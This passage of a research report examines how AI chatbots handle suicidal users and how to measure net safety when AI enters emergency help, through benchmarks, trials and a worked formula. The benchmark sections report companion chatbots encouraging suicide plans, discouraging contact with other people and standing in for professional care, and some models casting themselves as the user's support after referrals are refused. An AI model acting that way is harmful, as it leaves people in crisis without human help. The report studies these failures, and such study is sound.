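Search engines have displayed helpline notices since 2010, making them one of the longest-running examples of this approach. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined searches on Google and Bing in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google displayed notices in all four places and Bing only in the first two. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% made further suicide-related searches, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, and the difference was not significant. However, Cheng and Yom-Tov could not observe phone calls, so they could not distinguish people who read the number and dialled it from people who ignored the notice.

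*Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, 2025) surveyed British adults who had recently been suicidal and had used specialist mental health services. Of those who had gone online for suicide-related reasons, 85% had seen prevention messages, and 45% of that group had interacted with one. "Interacted" could mean calling a helpline or just following a link, so the share who called was probably much lower. On average, respondents rated the messages as neither helpful nor harmful.

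Even people who visit a helpline's website often don't contact the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's site. About 70% have high scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them.

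The most useful evidence comes from a randomised trial that Koko ran in 2017. Everyone the system flagged saw a list of crisis resources. Half of the app's users had a version that also asked how likely they were to use the resources, and only 22% said "very likely". The others could select their reasons for hesitating and read a short response. Of these, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% did not want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. Those worried about the police read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

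When Koko followed up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the people with this version said they had used a crisis resource, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of the people in the trial replied, and if none of the rest used a resource, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. The results also rely on people's own reports, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko. In both groups, only about 5% said they had used a suicide hotline, while 14% to 19% said they had used a crisis text line. Offering only a phone number may therefore miss people who would accept help by text.

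On these figures, a chatbot company might get more people to use crisis resources by addressing their concerns than by improving its detector. Suppose the 1,350 people whom the detector correctly flags use crisis resources at the lower rates for Koko's users. About 218 would use one after seeing a list, and 277 if the chatbot also addressed their concerns, a gain of 59. If a perfect detector found all 1,500 people but the chatbot displayed only the list, about 242 would use one, a gain of 24. Koko's users were mostly young and had come to the app for support, so the exact numbers will not carry over to ChatGPT. Some of these people would also have sought help without any prompting.

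Koko's follow-up message also checks whether the person made contact, a last step that is rarely taken. A chatbot could make a similar check a few hours after a referral, or the next time the user opens it. Silence would be hard to interpret, because the user may be asleep, annoyed or in serious danger. High-risk users on Koko were slightly less likely to reply, although that difference could have been due to chance. In a warm handoff, the first helper stays until the counsellor answers, so they know whether the transfer worked.

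### When the person says no

Many people probably refuse a referral, as the frustrated respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* did. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 adults who had used AI for emotional support. The more severe their mental health problems, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Most were already receiving clinical care, so many of those who didn't want escalation were presumably rejecting a kind of help they knew.

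All 17 chatbots in the test by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help after the first disclosure, almost always in their first reply and with a specific resource. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

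Chatbots that kept repeating referrals were not necessarily more attentive. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. It answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This reply is kind and may keep someone safe for an hour, but it also makes the chatbot a more attractive alternative to a person.

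Asking users what was stopping them from getting help had worked on Koko, but chatbots rarely did this. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 2% asked. The saved reasoning in SAFE-Teen may explain why. When a model had noticed a risk but decided to skip a necessary step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused help.

Nepal and colleagues used the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. In a real conversation, the app might have kept a banner with a crisis number on the screen. The simulated users also refused with the same scripted lines, whereas a real person might explain, hesitate or change their mind.

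### The dispute over bare referral

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some chatbots respond to crises in ways that mainly protect their developers from liability. Giving a templated hotline message and then refusing to discuss the crisis can leave someone who has no other help without support, and may discourage them from trying again. Their example is a teenager who opens up for the first time and feels dismissed by a standard message.

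The researchers want chatbots to act more like the teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to recognise a crisis and guide people to support. Such a chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking before and during the referral, and look for a next step the person could accept. It might help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would be open about its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, and the researchers want stricter safeguards for younger children.

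Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, supported the work, and seven of the paper's 14 authors worked there during at least part of the writing. Two more work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. The paper suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow approved guidelines for crisis support, which could benefit Microsoft directly. The paper reports no trial of such a chatbot, and these interests are a reason to want better evidence, though they do not make the argument wrong. Nepal and colleagues, who also see promise in training community helpers, note that efforts to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, although Koko's trial is an encouraging exception.

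Clinical bodies have generally been more cautious. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in crisis management. The same paper describes work that supports using AI to assist practitioners but not as a crisis resource, partly because software cannot take on a therapist's obligations or accountability. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who run online communities not to take on the role of mental health professionals, but to support a person at risk while connecting them to a crisis service, and to call 911 if they believe suicide may be imminent. This guidance is for human moderators, who can make the call themselves, whereas a chatbot would usually have to persuade the user to make it.

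Both sides want the chatbot to refer people to human help, but they disagree about how much else it should do. The right answer depends partly on what the person would do if the chatbot stopped talking. Someone who would call a crisis line is better off with a short, firm referral, while someone who would be left alone may be safer with a decent conversation. The chatbot usually cannot tell which situation the person is in, although it could ask whether they have someone to call.

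Whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user depends partly on how it responds. It should stop and refer the user if it encourages suicide, but the case for continuing is much stronger if it listens well and keeps steering the person towards help. The bare template that Kaveladze and colleagues criticise also seems uncommon among current models. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, most chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal.

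### What companies do and what the law requires

Besides Trusted Contact, OpenAI displays local helplines in ChatGPT and can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier on its Claude app scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with ways to reach human support. Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, introduced a pop-up in 2024 that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Most of these features display a number or link and rely on the user to make contact. They can also fail to appear, as ChatGPT Health's banner did in many of the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

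California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

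An operator can satisfy both laws by displaying a crisis line number. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year. In the earlier example, a company would report 11,335 notices, of which 1,350 went to people in danger and perhaps 218 led someone to use a crisis resource. A company with a worse detector could report more notices and look more diligent.

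### What the crisis benchmarks score

Researchers have built several benchmarks to compare how chatbots handle crisis conversations. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring that closely follows the routing steps. One LLM plays 100 users, most of them at some risk of suicide, and a second LLM judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. The judge works through up to 35 questions, so developers can see where a conversation went wrong. In a separate validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed with one another fairly well (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the LLM judge agreed with them about as closely.

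VERA-MH tests models directly, without the apps around them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead tested publicly available products. Its benchmark, MIRROR-Eval, consists of 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which simulated users either have suicidal thoughts or are planning suicide. The researchers counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging contact with other people.

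| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, so its poor result was not mainly a failure of detection. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, scored 5.4% for coverage of crisis referrals, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps also took the place of professional care more often as the danger grew, about twice per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and nearly six times when the user was planning suicide. If real users respond to this behaviour, they would be most likely to lose contact with human help when they needed it most.

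The gap between the best and worst products is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact rates are less certain. GPT-5.4 judged all the conversations, including those with its successor GPT-5.5. Six experts checked whether the behaviour definitions made sense, but not whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Two of them disagreed with the definition of substituting for professional care.

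SAFE-Teen is the largest of the three benchmarks, with 32,555 conversations. The chatbots tested failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without instructions about teenage users and 24.9% with them. A chatbot failed a criterion if it did so in any of the roughly nine versions of a scenario, so these figures are not shares of conversations. The instructions reduced emotional dependence failures from 54% to 15%. When a teenager declined outside help, emotional dependence failures rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them. A few sentences of instructions may therefore make a chatbot less likely to take the place of the people it recommends, although they did not help it notice indirect suicide risk.

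All three benchmarks score what the chatbot writes to a simulated user, who cannot call anyone. VERA-MH explicitly excludes pop-ups and any human intervention outside the chat, so adding a warm handoff would not raise a company's score. A chatbot could also get full marks for guiding users to human care with a message that real people skip. To find out whether people use the resources, a company would have to follow up with real users after the conversation ends, as Koko did by asking, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?"

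## Measuring net safety with and without the system

Koko's follow-up question can show whether people got help after using a system, but not how many would have got help without it. It also misses people who never use the system, such as callers whose helpline has lost staff. A measure of net safety has to cover both users and non-users.

### A formula for net safety

The formula below gives the change in the number of people who get the right help in time:

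Net change = people newly reached × (success with AI − success with nothing) − people diverted × (success with the human channel − success with AI) − harm to those still using the human channel

In symbols, this is *N*(*a* − *z*) − *D*(*h* − *a*) − *C*(*h* − *k*). The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | People who would have done nothing and now use the AI | 1,200 |
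| *D* | People who would have called and use the AI instead | 400 |
| *C* | People who still call | 3,600 |
| *z* | Success rate with nothing | 0.1 |
| *a* | Success rate with the AI | 0.6 |
| *h* | Success rate of the human channel without the AI | 0.9 |
| *k* | Success rate of the human channel once the AI is in use | 0.9, then 0.8 |

In a hypothetical city with 10,000 emergencies a year, 4,000 people would call for help without an AI system and 6,000 would do nothing. Of these, 3,600 of the callers and 600 of the others would get the right help, or 4,200 people in all. The AI reaches 1,200 of the people who would have done nothing, and 600 more of them get the right help. It also diverts 400 people who would have called, and 120 fewer of them get the right help. The net gain is 480 people. At that rate, the AI would have to divert 2,000 people, half of all callers, to cancel out the benefit.

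Now suppose the human service also gets worse, perhaps because the city has cut call-takers, and its success rate falls to 0.8. Among the 3,600 people who still call, 360 fewer get help, so the gain drops from 480 to 120.

The human service's success rate matters most in this example because it applies to the most people. A one-percentage-point change in it affects 36 people, compared with 16 for the AI's success rate. Improving the AI's success rate from 0.6 to 0.7 would help 160 more people, less than half the number who lost help when the human service's success rate fell. In a city where more people used the AI than called the human service, the AI's success rate would matter more.

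Tests of standalone performance, including the crisis benchmarks, help estimate only *a*. If an equally accurate AI reached 200 non-callers and diverted 1,200 callers, 260 fewer people would get the right help, even with no decline in the quality of the human service.

The formula assumes that diverted callers are typical, but people may turn to a chatbot mainly when their symptoms are ambiguous, and a call-taker might also do worse than usual with those cases. It also weights every emergency equally, so a deployer should calculate the result separately for heart attacks, suicidal crises and other emergencies. People who ask the AI and then call count as still calling, and any harm from the delay lowers *k*.

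### Randomised trials with real patients

A randomised trial can give some people the system and leave the others with their usual sources of help. Because assignment is random, the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the system. Bean and colleagues used this design, but the illnesses in their study were hypothetical.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with outpatients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in 2025, the researchers randomly selected half of the online appointments with participating physicians and sent those patients a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of these visits.

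Hospital revisits within two weeks fell by a marginally significant 1.2 percentage points among everyone who received the link, including those who ignored it. If the link made no difference to people who ignored it, revisits must have fallen by about 7 points among the 17% who used the chatbot (1.2 ÷ 0.17). A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the 1.2-point figure, because the 7-point figure applies to patients who choose to use it.

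Fewer revisits could mean that patients recovered or that they still needed care but did not return. The records also covered only one hospital, so they would miss visits elsewhere. A drop in hospital visits during an emergency would be similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that fewer people needed care or that fewer of those who needed it reached a hospital.

Access to the chatbot did not noticeably change how many people kept their appointments, so there was no sign that it diverted patients from visits they had already booked. But the trial could not show whether a chatbot affects the decision to seek care, because everyone in it had already made that decision. To study emergencies, researchers would have to offer a system to a random half of a large population before anyone fell ill, and track emergency calls, hospital admissions and deaths in both halves.

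### Harm to people who never use the system

A trial that randomises individuals can completely miss harm to the human channel. If a popular chatbot leads a city to cut call-takers, people in the control group wait longer too. Both groups then do worse, and the difference between them may not change.

Chen and colleagues tried to detect this kind of effect by randomly assigning a third of the physicians to see only patients without chatbot access. Patients without access had similar prescriptions and tests whether or not their physician also saw patients who had it. But only about 6% of all of a participating physician's patients, including walk-ins and people who ignored the link, would have used the chatbot. Physicians might change how they work if that share were much larger.

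*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used a stronger design to study help for young, educated job seekers in France. The study randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people, then randomly chose who would get it. After eight months, people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but this gain did not last. It also came partly at the expense of job seekers who were not in the programme, so the net benefit was very small.

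Callers compete for call-takers much as job seekers compete for jobs, so the design used to study job seekers could also measure harm to an emergency line. Researchers could offer a chatbot to no residents in some counties, half the residents in others and all residents in the rest. If people who weren't offered the chatbot did worse in the half-offer counties than in the counties with no offer, the chatbot would probably be harming the human service.

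The design works best when each county has its own call-takers. On the 988 line, contacts that a local centre does not answer in time roll over to a national backup, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. Extra demand in one state could therefore lengthen waits in others, including any that researchers are using as controls.

### Staggered rollouts

If a system will eventually be installed everywhere, researchers can randomise the order in which areas get it. This is called a stepped wedge trial, and the areas still waiting serve as the comparison. Chicago did not install its gunshot sensors in a random order, so Topper and Ferrazares had to assume that, without the sensors, response times would have changed in similar ways in the areas that had them and the areas that did not.

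Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers from six staggered evaluations. One said the design required "extreme coordination". Another had to return the funding for a planned trial because the local health board had started a competing programme. In Zambia, the official threshold for HIV treatment changed during a study. Such a change can distort a staggered trial badly because some areas already have the new service when it happens and others do not. Chatbots may be especially hard to study this way because companies update them so often that the last area to get one could receive a very different product from the first.

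Staggered trials may also miss slow effects. A team studying clinics in Zambia suggested that such trials suit interventions that work quickly. A chatbot could change the number of calls to a helpline within days, but staffing cuts and lost skills may take years to appear, by which time every area would have the chatbot. To detect these slower effects, a trial would have to introduce the chatbot much later in a few areas than in the rest.

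### Interrupted time series

When a system launches everywhere at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series, projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend this method for changes that begin at a clearly defined time. It therefore suits NHS 111 Online, which had a launch date in each area, better than ChatGPT, whose use in emergencies grew gradually.

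The method depends heavily on estimating the earlier trend correctly. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calls to the 988 crisis line rose by about 87% between July 2022 and September 2025, while texts rose by about 260%. If a chatbot diverted a tenth of callers, growth at that rate would return call volume to its previous level in about six months. A comparison series from somewhere without the new system helps separate its effect from other changes, which is why researchers commonly consider controlled designs more robust, according to *Are We in Control?*.

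### What happened when NHS 111 went online

Simpson and colleagues used an interrupted time series to study NHS 111 Online, which asks users about their symptoms and advises them what to do. England piloted the service in 2017 and expanded it rapidly in 2018. Of 38 possible areas, the researchers studied the 18 where they could match the phone and online data and the online service had run for at least a year by the end of 2019. They had at least 36 months of data for each area.

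The researchers related monthly calls to the number of people who used the online service that month, after allowing for the long-term trend, the season and a one-off jump at launch. They analysed each area separately and then combined the results. A rate ratio of 1.01 means that the outcome was 1% higher for every 1,000 online contacts in a month.

| Monthly outcome | Rate ratio per 1,000 online contacts | 95% interval |
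|---|---|---|
| Triaged phone calls | 1.013 | 0.996 to 1.029 |
| All phone calls | 1.008 | 0.992 to 1.025 |
| Ambulance referrals or advice to call 999, phone and online | 1.067 | 1.035 to 1.100 |
| Advice to go to an emergency department or similar, phone and online | 1.050 | 1.010 to 1.092 |
| Advice to contact primary care, phone and online | 1.051 | 1.027 to 1.076 |

Simpson and colleagues found no clear change in phone calls, although the 18 areas had almost 600,000 online contacts, and concluded that there was no substantial shift away from the phone line. But triaged calls fell in four areas, and the results varied widely. Diversion from the phone line and bridging to it could also have cancelled each other out.

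The result also depends on how the researchers modelled the trend. When they allowed the trend to curve, the total number of calls fell by 3% to 4% per 1,000 online contacts, although this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. NHS 111 was answering roughly 15 million calls a year, or about 33,000 a month in an average area, so a 3% fall is roughly 1,000 calls a month, though areas differ greatly in size. So one reasonable model suggests that online contacts replaced almost no calls, while another is compatible with about one fewer call for every online contact.

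The increase in ambulance advice should also be interpreted carefully, because the researchers added online advice to phone referrals. With no drop in calls, the total would rise even if the online service were no more cautious than the phone line. The two kinds of advice also have different consequences, since the phone service sends an ambulance request directly, while the online service tells the user to call 999.

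The researchers counted the advice people were given, not the care they received, and could not link online users to hospital records because the online data did not identify them. They also had no control areas because the service had spread so quickly, so something else could have caused the changes. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone was safer.

In a survey from the wider project, reported in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021), 67.5% of online users said they had fully followed the advice, compared with 88% of callers. Within seven days, 31% of online users had contacted no health service, compared with 16% of callers. Online advice may be less persuasive, but online users also differ from callers. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 61% of online users were aged 16 to 34, about twice the share among callers.

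About 35% of online users said they did not want to use the phone service. Some of them might not have sought help without the website, in which case it reached people the phone service would have missed. Turner and colleagues also found that clinicians' call-backs, or requests for them, fell by 5.4% per 1,000 online contacts, so the website may have replaced some conversations with clinicians even if it did not reduce calls.

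Running both services costs more than running the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts move online. A health service trying to save money would therefore want to move many callers online. In the invented city, moving 38% of callers online would reduce the gain from 480 people to 144, even without any cuts to the phone line.

### Linking calls to hospital records

Linked records can show whether people got care after they received advice. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, connected 3.6 million NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to emergency department records. They found that 11% of patients went to an emergency department after the service advised them to look after themselves or seek primary care. A study that counted only the advice would have misclassified these patients as not going to an emergency department.

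Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, used linked records to follow people who hung up before speaking to anyone. They compared 19,056 of these abandoned calls in the Bradford area with 168,609 calls that NHS 111 triaged. Within 72 hours, 5.8% of the people who hung up made an emergency department visit classed as non-avoidable, compared with 18% of those who got through. The people who hung up also arrived later, after a median of 10 hours instead of 8.

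Getting through may have led more people to go to hospital, but the people who hung up may also have been less ill. Nobody had triaged them, so the researchers could not separate these two explanations. The researchers also could not identify about a fifth of the callers who hung up, or tell who had gone on to use NHS 111 Online. Linking that service's records would help to measure how many callers moved to it, but would not show what the same people would have done without it. For that, researchers would also need a randomised trial or a staggered rollout.

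### Patient outcomes in a Kenyan trial

AI can also change how well the human channel serves the people who use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without an AI tool that used GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

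The researchers measured how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two doctors from an expert panel independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which patients had been in the AI group.

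Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But the mix of clinics differed between the groups, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a clear benefit. The effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

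The AI improved the officers' notes. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. A study that measured only the notes would have reported a clear success, although it is uncertain whether patients did better.

The trial also measured the AI in actual use. Doctors rated 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed it in only 19.5% of the alerts. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of the alerts.

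Researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. Losses this small would normally not matter, but each group had only about 100 treatment failures. Missing people could matter even more in a trial on emergencies, because someone who does not answer the phone may be in hospital or dead. Researchers would also need to check hospital and death records.

The trial is a good model for measuring outcomes, but it provides no evidence on whether AI draws people away from emergency care. It excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and everyone in it had already come to a clinic.

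### What to record and when to stop

Many organisations do not monitor their AI even after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored theirs in 2024. A deployer that starts recording results only after launch will have no baseline, so it should start well before, ideally a year ahead to capture seasonal variation.

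*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* recommends deciding in advance what to track, how often, who will review the results, and what would trigger a change or suspension. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends a plan for returning to an earlier version after an update. Deployers could adapt the example stopping rules below.

| What to record | Before launch | After launch | Example of a stopping rule |
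|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and abandoned calls in the human channel | Figures for each hour of the day | Every week | Pause if 911 answering falls below the standard it met before launch |
| What people would do without the AI | Survey of the public | Survey of a random sample of users | Pause if estimated losses from diversion exceed gains from new reach |
| Care received | Time from first symptoms to care | The same, from linked records or follow-up calls | Pause if care is clearly later than in comparison areas |
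| Deaths and serious harm | Usual rate | Review of every known case after reassuring advice | Pause at once if a review finds a fault likely to recur |
| Staff's ability to work without the AI | Timed drill | Repeat drills, including at night | Stop expanding if staff could no longer cope with a failure |

The US has standards for some human channels. NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* sets a target of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20 seconds. For 988, SAMHSA set local centres a goal of answering more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026, according to GAO. The 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) lists how many contacts each state answered, lost or passed to the national backup. A deployer should watch these local figures as well as the national ones, because national figures can stay steady when the backup answers contacts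 that a declining local centre misses.

A stopping rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a centre normally answers 92% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. If it takes 1,000 calls a week, it will fall below 90% by chance about once every two years, but if it takes only 100, this will happen in nearly one week in five. A centre that small should combine several weeks of data before it pauses the system, unless the drop is very large.

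To estimate diversion, the deployer has to ask users what they would have done otherwise. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker, which gave advice and then asked users what care they intended to seek. Asking before the advice as well would show whether people changed their minds. But in a possible emergency the advice has to come first, and the survey can wait until the person is safe. With the invented success rates, the AI does more good than harm if it diverts fewer than five callers for every three people it newly reaches and the human service does not get worse.

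The people who decide whether to stop a trial should not depend on the product's success. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours.

### Whether rare deaths make trials impractical

Some researchers may object that deaths are too rare for any realistic trial to detect a difference. The Kenyan trial recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions among nearly 10,000 patients. Simulations suggested it would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

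Trials that measure more common outcomes need much smaller samples. In the invented city, the AI raises the share of people who get the right help from 42.0% to 46.8%. A trial would need about 1,700 emergencies in each group to detect this, even though only 16% of people use the AI. If one person in 100 has an emergency each year, researchers would have to follow about 170,000 people in each group for a year. That would be difficult for a university but much easier for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A trial that randomised whole areas would need more people, because people in the same area tend to have similar outcomes.

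Routine records can make large trials practical. *Implementing Germ Defence digital behaviour change intervention via all primary care practices* describes a trial of a website meant to reduce respiratory infections. The researchers randomised general practices in England and compared consultations per registered patient over 17 weeks, so they did not need to interview every patient.

A trial that measures common outcomes, such as whether people get help in time, could miss a difference in deaths because timely help does not guarantee survival. Reviewing individual cases helps fill this gap. If a chatbot told someone with crushing chest pain to stay at home, its developer could tell from that case alone that something had gone wrong.

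### Whether it is wrong to withhold a helpful tool

A deployer might also object that people will die while researchers wait for results. This concern is serious, since delaying the AI in the invented city for a year would leave 480 people without help they could have had. But if the city launched the version that diverts 1,200 callers and reaches few others, 260 fewer people would get help each year. The city may not know before launch which version it has.

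If the two outcomes are equally likely, launching everywhere at once would help 220 more people over two years, on average. Offering the AI to a random half of the city in the first year, and then to everyone or no one depending on the results, would help 295. This assumes a year is long enough to get the right answer. Over two years, launching everywhere at once is better only if the city is at least 62% sure the AI is the good version. Over five years, it would have to be about 83% sure, because a mistake would last longer.

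Prost and colleagues argue that even a short delay in providing an intervention is hard to justify without genuine uncertainty about whether its benefits outweigh its harms, or about how well it works in practice. A staggered trial still has to meet this requirement, even though everyone eventually gets the system. But if a deployer can't launch everywhere at once anyway, randomising the order need not delay the overall rollout.

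It is too late to withhold general-purpose chatbots from a large control group, and people in any control group could use another chatbot. Companies can still randomise individual features. For example, OpenAI could show a button that dials 911 to half of the users who describe a possible heart attack, give the other half the usual written advice, and compare how many in each group reach hospital and how quickly.
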